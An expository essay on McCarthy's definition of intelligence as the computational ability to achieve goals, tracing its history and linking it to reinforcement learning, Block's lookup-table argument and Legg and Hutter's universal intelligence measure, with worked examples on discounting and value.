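# Intelligence as the computational ability to achieve goals, from McCarthy to "reward is enough"

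## Agents, goals and rewards: the basic concepts

Researchers in artificial intelligence have never agreed on what intelligence is, but one long-lived proposal, from John McCarthy, who gave the field its name in the 1950s, ties it to success in reaching goals. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, took up the definition in a short essay, which Andy Matuschak dates to July 2016 in his notes on *The Definition of Intelligence*. Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn from the consequences of their actions to maximise a numerical signal called the reward. In that field, an engineer specifies a goal as a reward to maximise. Sutton and three co-authors went further in *Reward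 is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which proposed that intelligence and the abilities that go with it can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward.

### The agent–environment loop

Reinforcement learning distinguishes between the agent, which is the system that makes decisions, and the environment, which is everything else. At each step, the agent receives an observation and picks an action, and the environment returns a new observation and a single number, the reward. This repeats for the length of a chess game or the working life of a robot. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the field's standard textbook, propose that any problem of learning goal-directed behaviour can be reduced to three signals passing between the agent and the environment: the agent's choices, the information it bases them on, and the rewards that define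 its goal. They concede that this framework may not represent every such problem usefully.

The boundary between agent and environment lies further inside the body than most people would put it. A robot's motors and sensors belong to the environment, and so do an animal's muscles, skeleton and eyes. When Silver and colleagues describe a squirrel as an agent, they mean the squirrel's brain, which receives sensations from the body and sends motor commands to it. Sutton and Barto's rule is that whatever the agent cannot change arbitrarily lies outside it. By this rule the reward is also outside, even if a circuit in the robot's own casing computes it, because the reward sets the agent's task and an agent that could rewrite it at will would have no task left. The agent may still know a great deal about its environment, just as someone can know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and be unable to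 solve it.

The environment keeps changing while the agent computes its next action. In an example from Silver and colleagues, a lion attacks while the agent is still deciding whether to run.

The history is the full record of observations and actions up to the present. Histories grow without limit, so in practice an agent usually works from a state, which is a description of the situation at one moment. A state has the Markov property if, given the state and the action, the probabilities of what comes next do not depend on anything earlier. A still photograph of a ball in flight lacks this property because it does not show which way the ball is moving. Adding the ball's velocity is enough to supply it, if we ignore wind and spin. Sutton and Barto treat the property as a requirement on the description rather than on the world, so a state that leaves out something relevant should be expanded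 to include it.

A decision problem whose states have the Markov property is a Markov decision process. A single function, p(s′, r | s, a), fully describes its behaviour by giving the probability of arriving in state s′ with reward r after taking action a in state s.

An agent's policy is a rule that gives its action for each state or history. The rule can include chance, as in "search with probability 0.7, otherwise wait."

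### Return, discounting and value

An agent that grabbed the largest reward on offer at every step would often do badly, since a good reward now can close off better ones later. The quantity to maximise is therefore a total over time, the return. In a game with a definite end it can be the plain sum of the rewards. For tasks that go on indefinitely the plain sum is useless: a reward of 1 at every step adds up to infinity, and so does a reward of 2, and the comparison breaks down. The usual repair is to discount later rewards:

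G = R1 + γR2 + γ²R3 + …

Here R1 is the reward at the first step, R2 is the reward at the second, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is below 1 and the rewards stay within fixed limits, the sum is finite. For example, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9.

Suppose an agent can have either a reward of 8 at the first step or a reward of 10 at the third step, with no other rewards. The first option has a return of 8 whatever the discount factor γ is, and the second has a return of 10γ². With γ = 0.9, the second return is 10 × 0.81 = 8.1, so waiting is better. With γ = 0.8, it is 10 × 0.64 = 6.4, so taking the earlier reward is better. The best action changes at a γ of about 0.894, even though the rewards stay the same, because γ determines how much future rewards count. At γ = 0, the agent considers only the next reward, and Sutton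 and Barto call such an agent "myopic".

The return at each step equals the next reward plus γ times the return at the following step, so one can calculate returns by working backwards from the end. Just before the third step the late reward is worth 10, one step earlier it is worth 9, and one step before that it is worth 8.1.

The environment usually involves chance, so an agent cannot know its return in advance. The value of a state under a given policy is the expected return from that state, which is the average of the possible returns weighted by their probabilities. In golf, for example, if each stroke gives a reward of −1 and there is no discounting, the value of a ball's position is minus the expected number of strokes the player needs from there.

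Reward and value can easily differ, as one of the textbook's examples shows. A robot collects empty cans in an office, and its battery is either high or low. It can search for cans, stand still and wait for people to bring them, or, when the battery is low, go and recharge. If the battery runs flat, someone has to rescue the robot, which gives a reward of −3 and returns the battery to high. Sutton and Barto leave the other quantities as symbols. Suppose that searching brings 2 cans on average and waiting brings 1, with a reward of 1 per can. Suppose also that each search has an even chance of lowering the battery by one level, from high to low or from low to flat, and that γ is 0.9. If the robot always searches when the battery is high, what should it do when the battery is low?

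If it recharges, it earns nothing on that step and starts the next one with a high battery, so the value of "low" is 0.9 times the value of "high". The value of "high" is 2, for the cans, plus 0.9 times the average of the two values, since the battery is equally likely to stay high or drop. Solving these two equations gives 13.8 for "high" and 12.4 for "low". The same method works for the other choices.

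| With a low battery, the robot | Expected reward on that step | Value of "low" | Value of "high" |
|---|---|---|---|
| recharges | 0 | 12.4 | 13.8 |
| waits | 1 | 10.0 | 11.8 |
| searches | −0.5 | 6.3 | 8.8 |

Waiting gives the highest immediate reward, so a robot that considered only that reward would wait. Recharging gives no reward but is still the best policy, because it returns the robot to the state in which searching is safe.

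### Goal, utility, reward and return

People use these four words almost interchangeably, which causes a lot of confusion about reinforcement learning. A robot in a maze is enough to show how they differ.

The goal is the state the agent aims for, in this case, being out of the maze. By itself, the goal does not specify whether a quick escape is better than a slow one, or how much risk of damage is acceptable on the way.

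A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. In the simplest use, the numbers only rank the outcomes. When the agent has to choose between gambles, the gaps between the numbers also matter, because the agent weights each number by the probability of its outcome. *On Tasks and Rewards*, a set of lecture slides from McGill University, contains two instructions that show how a ranking differs from a bare requirement. The first, "Reach the goal in less than 10 steps in expectation", sorts ways of behaving into acceptable and unacceptable. The second ranks them, preferring arrival in 5 steps, then arrival within 10, and otherwise no attempt at all.

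A reward function assigns a number to each state, action or history as the agent goes along, rather than to the outcome as a whole. For mazes, Sutton and Barto mention a reward of −1 for every step before the escape. The return is the total for one run, so it is −5 for an escape after five steps and −10 after ten. The return ranks whole runs, as a utility function does, but the reward function and the discounting determine that ranking.

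A reward can fail to express the designer's goal. Sutton and Barto ask their readers why a maze robot does not improve when its designer gives it +1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, with no discounting. An escape after five steps has a return of 1, and so does an escape after five thousand, so the reward doesn't favor faster escapes. Discounting makes earlier escapes worth more. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth about 0.66 at the fifth step and about 0.39 at the tenth.

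The effect is more drastic if we take the version with −1 per step and add 2 to the reward at every step inside the maze. Each step then earns +1, so the robot does best by never leaving. In a discounted task that never ends, adding a constant c to every reward would be harmless, because it adds c/(1 − γ) to the value of every state and does not change their order.

Designers can also miss the goal by rewarding steps they expect to lead to it. Sutton and Barto advise against rewarding a chess program for capturing pieces, since it might learn to capture them even when doing so loses the game. The reward should specify what the designer wants achieved, and the agent should learn how to achieve it. Whether a suitable reward exists for every goal is a separate question. According to Sutton's reward hypothesis, one does, because maximising expected cumulative reward captures all of what we mean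 by goals.

### Trial and error, planning, imitation and prediction

All the probabilities in the can-collecting example are known, so the values in the table and the best policy can be calculated without running the robot. This is planning with a known model. McCarthy describes the classical version, in which a program starts with general facts about the effects of actions, facts about the particular situation and a statement of the goal, and from these generates a strategy, most often just a sequence of actions. Planning can be very hard even when all the facts are known, as the Rubik's cube shows, because of the computation it requires.

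Without the probabilities, such as how often a search flattens a low battery, the robot can still try each action, record the discounted rewards that follow, and average them. Sutton and Barto note that these averages converge on the true values as the number of visits to each state grows without limit. This is learning by trial and error, which, unlike planning alone, can discover facts that nobody supplied. But the robot must sometimes act without knowing whether the action is any good, and it has to run flat a few times to learn that searching on a low battery is a bad idea. It also has to keep balancing actions that already seem to work against actions it has barely tried. Many systems combine the two methods by learning a model of the environment from experience and then planning with it.

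Imitation needs neither a model nor a reward. The learner receives examples of situations paired with what somebody did in them, and is trained to do the same. This can prevent many flat batteries. But if the human operator whose choices the robot copies always waited when the battery was low, a perfect imitator also waits, for a value of 10.0 where 12.4 was available, and its training data contains no sign of the difference. According to McGill lecture slides on the 2021 paper *Reward is Enough*, which share its title, a learner trained on labelled examples is solving the teacher's problem, with the teacher's environment and goal.

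In prediction learning, the learner receives a stream of data, guesses what comes next and corrects itself when the guess is wrong. A robot trained this way could learn exactly how likely its battery is to run flat, but it would still have no reason to recharge, because a forecast doesn't rank outcomes as better or worse. Reinforcement learners also use prediction. In the abstract of a Stanford talk, Sutton (2023) divides the agent into four learned parts: perception, which constructs the state; a policy; a value function; and a model of how one state leads to the next. The value function predicts return, and the model predicts the next state.

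Large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, are hard to place in this scheme. Their basic training is to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text that people wrote, which can be described as either prediction or imitation. In Dwarkesh Patel's 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Sutton takes the second view. He says the models learn what a person did in a given situation but never learn how the world responds to them. Patel objects that next-token prediction is itself a goal. Sutton answers that it is not, because the predictions do not influence the tokens. Patel then points out that developers also train these models by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, and Sutton accepts that the models can have a goal there, which is to find the proof. But he regards mathematics as closer to standard planning, and holds that a learner has to learn from experience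 what its actions do in the physical world.

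## McCarthy's definition and what he meant by it

Sutton's complaint that language models have no goal matters only if intelligence has something to do with goals, a view in which he follows McCarthy. In a set of questions and answers for lay readers, McCarthy defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world." He added that people, many animals and some machines have it, in varying kinds and degrees, and he warned that other researchers did not share all the opinions in the text.

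The version on McCarthy's Stanford website is dated 12 November 2007, but that is a revision. A copy that KurzweilAI.net published in 2001 has the same definition and gives 4 April 2000 as the original date, and Silver and colleagues cite a version from 1998. So McCarthy had settled on this wording by 2000 at the latest, after trying several others in the more than forty years since he began working on artificial intelligence full time.

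### The Dartmouth wording

The name "artificial intelligence" comes from a funding request, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, in which McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked the Rockefeller Foundation to support a two-month study by ten people in the summer of 1956. They did not define intelligence, but started from the conjecture that every feature of it can in principle be described so precisely that a machine can simulate it. They hoped to find out how machines could use language, form concepts, improve themselves and solve "problems now reserved for humans".

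A better-known formula describes the task as getting machines to act in "ways that would be called intelligent if a human were so behaving". Cordeschi (2007), in *AI Turns Fifty*, a history of the field's origins, attributes it to the 1955 document. In the full text, however, it appears in a mailing list at the end, which covers people who had taken part in the summer project or visited it, so the list must date from 1956 or later. The formula also opens with the words "For the present purpose", and the purpose was to decide who should receive documents. This is weak evidence that McCarthy ever held the formula as a considered definition of intelligence.

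The idea behind it was older. Cordeschi identifies Anthony Oettinger as a forerunner, who in 1952 described machine intelligence as performing functions that we attribute to intelligent behaviour when living organisms perform them. Oettinger had written a program for EDSAC, an early computer at Cambridge, that simulated a child on a shopping trip. The program searched shops at random for an article, stored the location of the shop that had it, and went straight there the next time.

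The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* objects that formulas of this kind leave open whether a program shows intelligence by doing something that would show intelligence in a child. McCarthy later gave an example that supports the objection, although he was discussing IQ tests at the time. It suggests that a sign of intelligence in a person may not be one in a machine. A child's ability to repeat a long string of digits correlates well with the child's other intellectual abilities, but the same task is trivial for even a very limited computer.

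Goals come up in the Dartmouth proposal where its four organisers describe their own research plans. Marvin Minsky, then a junior fellow at Harvard, described a machine that receives a criterion of success or failure and learns "goal-seeking" behaviour by trial and error. This is close to what we now call reinforcement learning. McCarthy was more sceptical, and thought that trial and error would never produce very complicated behaviour if it worked directly on the relation between sensory data and movements. He thought it had to work at a higher level of abstraction, where a system forms conjectures in some language and tests them.

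### The 1969 definition

McCarthy published his fullest definition with Patrick Hayes in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969). They begin by granting that a sufficient condition for general intelligence is easy to give. A machine meets it if it can pass for a human being for half an hour while a sophisticated observer asks the questions. The mathematician Alan Turing proposed this test in 1950. McCarthy and Hayes think it is a bad target for research because anyone who aims at it must spend effort on superficial human traits. They complain that even Turing was drawn into discussing how a machine might imitate laziness and mistakes in arithmetic.

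They then consider a purely behavioural definition, on which a machine is intelligent if it solves certain problems that require intelligence in humans, or if it survives in an intellectually demanding environment. They find this vague. Someone might be able to sharpen it, they say, but they do not try, and turn instead to what goes on inside the machine. On their definition an entity is intelligent if it meets four conditions:

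- It has an adequate model of the world, which includes mathematics and an understanding of its own goals and mental processes.
- It is clever enough to answer a wide variety of questions from this model.
- It can get more information from outside when it needs to.
- It can carry out tasks in the world "as its goals demand and its physical abilities permit".

McCarthy and Hayes wanted the system to use its model of the world to answer questions such as "What will happen if I do a certain action?", "What is 3 + 3?" and "What does he want?" The system also has to judge whether it can work something out by itself or must ask somebody.

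McCarthy and Hayes divide intelligence in this sense into two parts. The epistemological part is a representation of the world from which the solutions to problems follow. The heuristic part is the mechanism that finds those solutions and decides what to do. A person who understands a Rubik's cube but cannot solve it has only the epistemological part. McCarthy and Hayes thought most work in the field up to 1969 had gone into the heuristic part, and their own paper is entirely about the epistemological part.

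McCarthy and Hayes admitted two risks in defining intelligence by inner structure. People may be wrong about their own minds and only think they use facts, and some systems may pass every behavioural test without storing and manipulating facts. They accepted both risks because they thought machines built to manipulate facts offered the best chance of creating intelligence and understanding it.

The last of the four conditions already contains much of the later definition. It requires an entity to do what its goals demand, within the limits of its body. A paralysed person who works out how to escape from a burning building but cannot move does not fail this condition. The other three conditions have no counterpart in the later definition, which does not mention a model of the world.

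### "Not very fruitful"

McCarthy seems to have lost interest in definitions in the following years. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a draft for *Collier's Encyclopedia*, McCarthy (1978) calls the field the branch of computer science "concerned with making machines behave intelligently" but does not explain "intelligently." He writes that the scientific part of the work is to discover which intellectual mechanisms various problems require.

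He gave his reasons in an unpublished note, *Defining intelligence* (1983). He began by saying that defining intelligence is "not very fruitful" for AI or cognitive science, because researchers have to identify a collection of mechanisms and analyse each one separately. His examples include searching a tree of possibilities, matching patterns, learning from experience and non-monotonic inference, in which further facts may overturn a conclusion. For example, we infer that a bird can fly, then withdraw the inference when we learn that it is a penguin. Every program of the time had only a few of these mechanisms, and he was sure that others remained to be found.

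According to McCarthy, psychologists spent decades trying to separate human intelligence into distinct abilities but failed, because a single general factor, g, explained almost all the variation between people. He did not know whether the abilities they had looked for corresponded to the mechanisms that AI researchers study, and he thought it might be worth looking again.

McCarthy then attempted a definition anyway, and left readers to decide whether it was one. He deliberately uses undefined terms. He argues that there is no reason to expect each basic concept in a theory of intelligence to match some observable performance, just as physicists do not define a charmed quark by the measurements that detect it. In his view, the concepts explain one another, and only the whole group connects with behaviour. He puts the words that belong to this group in quotation marks.

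The attempt has two parts. First, an intelligent entity is "good at" "understanding" its situation from what it "observes" or "is told". Successful action may demonstrate this understanding but is not the same thing, since understanding also involves drawing the right inferences from what the entity "believes". Second, an intelligent entity is "good at" deciding what to do, "assuming it 'has' 'goals'". The quotation marks around "has" and "goals" leave open what it takes for a machine to have a goal. McCarthy wrote about this question elsewhere, using the thermostat as his example.

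By January 1987 McCarthy had stopped putting "goals" in quotation marks. In written answers for an interview, *AI: The Second Wave* (1987), he described AI as the science of methods for "the achievement of goals in complex situations" where information is partial. He argued that this science need not be about people, because the nature of a problem often dictates the methods that can solve it, so humans and machines will often have to use the same ones. He did not adopt this as his standard definition straight away. A draft encyclopedia article from the following year, *Artificial Intelligence* (1988), again opens with making machines "behave intelligently".

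The definition Sutton adopted is much less demanding than those of 1969 and 1983. Both earlier versions require a system to understand its situation, and in the 1983 note McCarthy insists that understanding is more than success. In the later definition, understanding matters only to the extent that it helps the system achieve its goals. It therefore allows a system that does equally well with no model of the world, which the 1969 definition excludes. Dropping the requirement to understand probably made the definition easier to adopt in reinforcement learning, where researchers measure success.

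### What the definition rules out

If intelligence is part of the ability to achieve goals, then resembling a human cannot be what makes something intelligent. When his interviewer in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007) spoke of using computers to "imitate" intelligence, McCarthy objected to the word. He said that the ability to do certain things is what counts, whether a human, "or a Martian, or a mechanism" does them.

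McCarthy called the Turing test one-sided for the same reason. A machine that passes it should certainly count as intelligent, but one that fails may simply know too little about humans to impersonate one. He also noted that some people readily take a rather dumb program for an intelligent one in restricted versions of the test, so passing one means little unless the judge knows the subject. He still expected research on human psychology and physiology to succeed eventually, along with research on the problems that the world presents to anyone with goals. He described the two approaches as being in a race, "but both racers seem to be walking".

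Intelligence is also not the same as an IQ score. IQ was originally the ratio of the age at which children normally reach a given score to the age of the child who reached it. This scale assumes that abilities develop in roughly the order in which children acquire them, which isn't true of programs. McCarthy observed that a program may have some abilities that children develop only as teenagers but lack others that two-year-olds have. He cited the psychologist Arthur Jensen's hypothesis that all normal humans share the same intellectual mechanisms and differ only in quantities, which McCarthy took to be things like speed and memory. If Jensen is right, a single number may describe people fairly well. Computers, by contrast, had plenty of speed and memory but too few mechanisms.

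Finally, under this definition, intelligence cannot be limited to people. McCarthy still uses human performance as a level to reach. He writes that the ultimate aim of AI is programs that solve problems and achieve goals in the world as well as humans do. This is a standard for how much intelligence a program has, and it would make no sense if intelligence were human by definition.

### Definition, gloss or research programme

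Right after the definition, McCarthy's imagined questioner asks whether there is a solid definition of intelligence that does not depend on relating it to human intelligence. McCarthy answers, "Not yet." This seems to contradict his own definition, which does not mention humans.

McCarthy resolves most of the puzzle by explaining that we cannot yet say in general which kinds of computational procedure we want to call intelligent, because we understand some of the mechanisms and not others. We can use his definition to look for intelligence in whatever computing helps achieve goals, but it doesn't list the procedures that qualify. Someone could similarly define vitamin C as whatever in fresh fruit prevents scurvy, and a chemist could start work from that definition without yet knowing the molecule. Until someone finds a general account, we have to identify intelligent procedures by example,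 and our main examples are human.

In his next answer, McCarthy says that intelligence is not a single thing, so whether a machine is intelligent is not a yes-or-no question. Programs can be very impressive at tasks that require only mechanisms researchers already understand well, and he would call such programs "somewhat intelligent".

McCarthy's sentence rules out more than a rough gloss for lay readers would, and he had been linking intelligence to goals, on and off, since 1969. Still, the sentence's setting and his low opinion of such definitions in 1983 give some support to reading it as a gloss. William Rapaport (2020), a philosopher and computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, argues in a commentary also called *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* that one-sentence definitions are acceptable only for dictionaries and quick overviews, and that really understanding a subject takes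 at least an encyclopedia article, a textbook or a research programme.

McCarthy's definition does not set out a research programme, although it could be read as one. Rapaport distinguishes definitions that describe what researchers have done from those that prescribe what they should do, and he puts the Dartmouth conjecture in the second group. McCarthy did have a programme, which was to express common-sense knowledge in mathematical logic and have machines reason from it, but his definition does not mention it. So Sutton could adopt the definition word for word while pursuing a different programme based on learning from reward.

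McCarthy's definition is best read as stating what a theory of intelligence has to explain, while leaving the explanation open. On that reading, he could offer it in good faith and still answer "Not yet" when asked for something solid. The reading fits less well with his view that when a computer needs enormous amounts of computation to match a person, as chess programs did, its designers have not understood the mechanisms that the task requires. He evidently wanted more than success, but he did not specify what in the definition.

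On this reading, McCarthy's definition does not settle whether maximising reward can produce intelligence, or whether it is a good way to do so. McCarthy did not rule it out. In undated lecture slides, he wrote that if the logical approach reached human-level AI, researchers would by then understand how to represent the information available for achieving goals. He added that a system that learned or evolved its abilities might reach the same level without giving anyone that understanding.

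## What the "computational part" of an ability is

Many things that help people achieve goals are not computation. A mountaineer needs strong legs, good boots, money for the trip and decent weather, as well as the ability to plan a route. Without the word "computational", McCarthy's definition would describe power, and the strongest and richest people would be the most intelligent. But he did not explain how to separate the computational part from the rest, which is much harder in some cases than in others.

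### Bodies, money, luck and notebooks

A physicist who becomes completely paralysed can no longer reach most of her goals, but she can still work out how a star collapses, and nobody would call her less intelligent. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block distinguishes dispositions from capacities. A disposition is what a system will actually do in response to each input. A capacity is what it would do if certain internal conditions also held, such as having working muscles. The physicist has lost the disposition to answer questions but kept the capacity, so "ability" in McCarthy's definition has to mean something like capacity.

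Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, similarly separates a machine's intelligence from its body. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had argued that intelligence requires a body, so Chen compares humans only with AI systems that have similar senses and ability to move, and treats any remaining difference as one of intelligence.

Computation that helps an agent reach its goals counts toward its intelligence only if the agent does it. A rich fool reaches many goals by paying for them. His money isn't computation, but much of what it buys is, such as the thinking his lawyer and accountant do for him. If he had made his fortune by noticing what other investors missed, he would deserve credit for that.

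Luck is easier to exclude. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) describe a game in which a questioner points to each of twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" Players get a note only by answering "Yes". By the thirteenth note, any sensible player answers "Yes" every time, but the players don't know that the questioner will shoot anyone who says "Yes" to that note. A dim player who never noticed the pattern might answer "No" and survive. Legg and Hutter conclude that intelligence lies in choosing what is most likely to work given what one knows, even if the choice turns out badly.

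It is harder to say whether stored knowledge belongs to the computational part of an ability. In *Extended Intelligence*, Barack and Jaegle (2022) adapt an example from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers about people with Alzheimer's disease. Notto finds his way around Manhattan by looking up directions in a notebook. Otto has no notebook but eventually reaches his museum by wandering along the regular street grid. Wotto has lost his phone in the woods and cannot find his car. Barack and Jaegle conclude that intelligence belongs to an agent together with its context, much as a battery, a wire and a socket can together light a bulb that none of them could light alone.

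They raise the obvious objection that a plant needs carbon dioxide to produce oxygen, but the carbon dioxide is not part of the plant. They answer it by excluding whatever the agent needs for every type of task, such as the oxygen it breathes. They offer this rule only as a guide to the central cases. As a complete test, it would give an odd result for notebooks. A notebook that contained only street directions would count as part of the intelligent system, but one that Notto relied on for everything would not, even though it would perform far more of the functions of a memory.

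McCarthy's wording suggests a different division. The street grid makes Otto's problem easier but doesn't compute anything, so it isn't in the computational part. Storing and looking up facts is part of computing wherever it happens, so the notebook belongs to the computational part of what Otto and his notebook can do together. Whether it belongs to Otto's own intelligence depends on where we draw the boundary of the agent, which the definition leaves open.

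### Block's lookup table

Block imagined a machine that relies on stored answers for everything. Someone converses with it by typing, for at most an hour. English has a finite number of words, so people could type only a finite number of conversations in that time. A large and clever team lists every conversation in which the machine's side makes sense, and records them all on tape. When the questioner types sentence A, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random, and types that conversation's second sentence, B. When the questioner types C, the machine repeats the process with the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and so on.

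The machine replies sensibly to anything, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it.

The tape could never fit in our universe, at least in this simple form. Block starts from an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine doesn't have to be buildable, because a definition of intelligence is a claim about a concept and a conceivable machine is enough to refute it.

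Block also responds to the objection that every program owes its intelligence to its programmers. He argues that programmers can give a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, and that what it then works out is the machine's own achievement. But if the lookup machine makes a clever pun, somebody on the team thought of that pun for that exact point in that conversation. He compares this with Jones, who seems to play brilliantly against two chess grandmasters at once but is only copying each one's moves against the other, without thinking about chess.

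Legg and Hutter reject Block's conclusion. They do not care whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or a gigantic table of precomputed answers, as long as it succeeds in a wide range of environments.

McCarthy's definition can support either side. If storage counts as computation, the table's whole ability is computational and the machine is highly intelligent. If only working things out counts, the team did nearly all the computation in advance, and the machine is like the rich fool with his lawyer. The second reading fits better with McCarthy's view that intelligence consists of many mechanisms, because the table has only one, matching text against a list.

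### Why the parts cannot be subtracted

It is tempting to measure the computational part by taking everything an agent can achieve and subtracting what its body, tools and money contribute. This would work if each of them made a separate contribution, but usually they interact. Suppose that two programs can control the can-collecting robot. The first sweeps the floor in straight lines and picks up whatever the robot bumps into. The second looks for cans through a camera and plans the shortest route between them. Suppose the robot then collects these numbers of cans per hour:

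| Program | Camera broken | Camera working |
|---|---|---|
| Sweeping | 4 | 4 |
| Planning | 2 | 12 |

An engineer who installs the planning program and repairs the camera raises the total from 4 cans to 12, but the program's share of that gain depends on which job is done first. If the engineer repairs the camera first, the repair adds nothing and the program adds 8. If the engineer installs the program first, the total falls by 2 and the repair then adds 10. The program's contribution is therefore either 8 or −2. We could use the average, 3, but it would be different for a robot with a different body.

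A better method is to hold everything else fixed and change only the program. With a working camera, the planning program collects 8 more cans per hour than the sweeping program, which is a valid result about robots with working cameras. But the sweeping program is better when the camera is broken, and the method does not determine which camera condition to hold fixed.

Barack and Jaegle find the same difficulty in comparing people. Fred is a master toolmaker in the Stone Age who has practiced for years and made several inventions. George lives in the year 3000 and pushes buttons that control an automated factory, so his tools are far better than Fred's. It might be fairer to imagine both of them raised from infancy in George's world. Barack and Jaegle think we can't assume that Fred would do better there. His success depended on a family that could get him an apprenticeship, a willingness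 to submit to authority for years, and fine control of his hands, and those advantages might not help him in George's world.

They argue that comparisons in a fixed setting are legitimate but measure performance on one task in one context. To get a general ranking, someone has to decide how much each task counts. Suppose agent A scores 1 on one test and 0 on another, while agent B scores 0.5 on both. If the tests count equally, the agents tie. If the first test counts for 60 per cent, A wins by 0.6 to 0.5.

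Barack and Jaegle infer that intelligence is incommensurable, meaning that no single scale can rank all agents. They may be right, but many useful comparisons are still possible. If one program did better than another in every body and environment we cared about, we could rank the two without choosing any weights. Ranking becomes difficult when each program does better in some cases, as with the two robot programs.

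Computing speed raises the same problem. A program designed for a fast computer may play terrible chess on a slow one, so we have to decide whether to hold the computer's speed fixed, and at what level.

### Chess and brute force

In the same set of questions and answers as his definition, McCarthy wrote that chess programs reached grandmaster level with few of a human player's intellectual mechanisms, "substituting large amounts of computation for understanding". One missing mechanism was dividing a position into parts, analysing each separately, and then considering how they interact. Chess programs treated the board as a whole and made up for the missing mechanism with thousands of times as much computation, or many millions of times in the case of IBM's Deep Blue. When he wrote, programs were still very bad at the board game Go, where this mechanism matters more.

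He gave another example of such a mechanism in his review *AI as Sport* (1997). In a passage quoted on the Chessprogramming wiki, he credits the computer scientist Barbara Liskov with showing that what chess books teach about certain endgames is closer to a method for picking the better of two positions than to a program. He thought AI would need such comparisons.

The review appeared a month after Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. McCarthy called the victory the culmination of 22 years of engineering and "a major sporting event", but regretted that competition had displaced science. Elsewhere, he compared this to geneticists organising fruit fly races and breeding flies to win them. Many others also played down the result. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) noted how many people were rushing to deny that the machine was intelligent. A year earlier, he had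 told his students that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players.

McCarthy attributed all this computation to the programmers' lack of understanding. He thought the computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough for intelligence if people had known how to program them. This is compatible with Jensen's hypothesis about people if speed distinguishes minds with the same mechanisms but cannot make up for a missing mechanism.

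McCarthy put the rate needed to beat a world chess champion by brute force at 200 million positions searched per second, the figure usually given for Deep Blue. In 2018 DeepMind reported about 60,000 positions per second for its program AlphaZero and about 60 million for Stockfish, a more conventional program that AlphaZero had beaten. These figures are now out of date, and later versions of Stockfish also use a neural network to judge positions.

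AlphaZero examined about a thousandth as many positions as Stockfish, but it did more than a thousandth of the computation, because it ran a large neural network on every position, while Stockfish at the time used a formula that was much quicker to compute. AlphaZero had also played millions of training games against itself. That computation happened before the match, like the work of Block's team, so it is left out if we count only what happens during play. But if we count AlphaZero's training, we should presumably also count the years that programmers spent improving Stockfish.

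The smaller search does show that AlphaZero was better at choosing which positions to examine. McCarthy had predicted that programs would play well with far less computation once researchers understood the mechanisms of human play. AlphaZero searched less without that understanding, because it learned from its own games how to judge positions.

Suppose two programs choose the same moves in the same time, but one does a thousandth of the other's computation. In this match they are equally good at achieving their goal. If both had to play on a slow computer, the program that needs less computation would still play well, while the other would play worse. Whether that program has more ability now depends on whether ability includes what a program could do with less computing power, or only its results under the present conditions.

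### Legg and Hutter's measure

Legg and Hutter count only results. They set out to measure an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they list McCarthy's definition among those with clear connections to their own. Their formula gives each agent a single score:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent, which they treat as a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history.
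- μ (mu) is an environment. It returns observations and rewards, with probabilities that depend on the history.
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. The limit of 1 makes discounting unnecessary.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
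- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with each extra bit. An environment of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one of 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score, which Legg and Hutter call its universal intelligence.

The weights favour simple environments because Legg and Hutter want to reward agents for preferring simple explanations. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 will expect 10 to come next, although a more complicated formula fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the next one.

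This measure ranks Deep Blue very low. It does extremely well in chess, but chess is only one environment and has a small weight. Legg and Hutter place Deep Blue below a very basic learner that records which action has brought reward after each observation and usually repeats the best one, because this learner gains a little in a great many environments.

The formula includes all environments, so we don't have to choose one to hold fixed. We still have some choice over the weights, because the length of the shortest program depends on the reference machine it is written for. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that a different machine can change the relative scores of agents, but they expect the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents if the machine is simple.

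This formula doesn't penalize an agent for using more computation. The agent and the environment take turns, so the agent can take as long as it needs to choose each action. This setup can't represent a lion that attacks while its prey is still deciding what to do. An agent scores higher if it learns from fewer observations, because it starts collecting rewards earlier, but not if it only calculates faster. AIXI, a theoretical agent, gets the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment that could explain its history, weighs all possible futures, and picks the action with the greatest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, since even the complexity K can't be computed in general.

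Legg and Hutter quote several other researchers who had already included resource limits in their definitions. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI, required appropriate behaviour "within some limits of speed and complexity". The inventor Ray Kurzweil defined intelligence as the ability to make the best use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals. The AI researcher Pei Wang defined it as the ability to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources.

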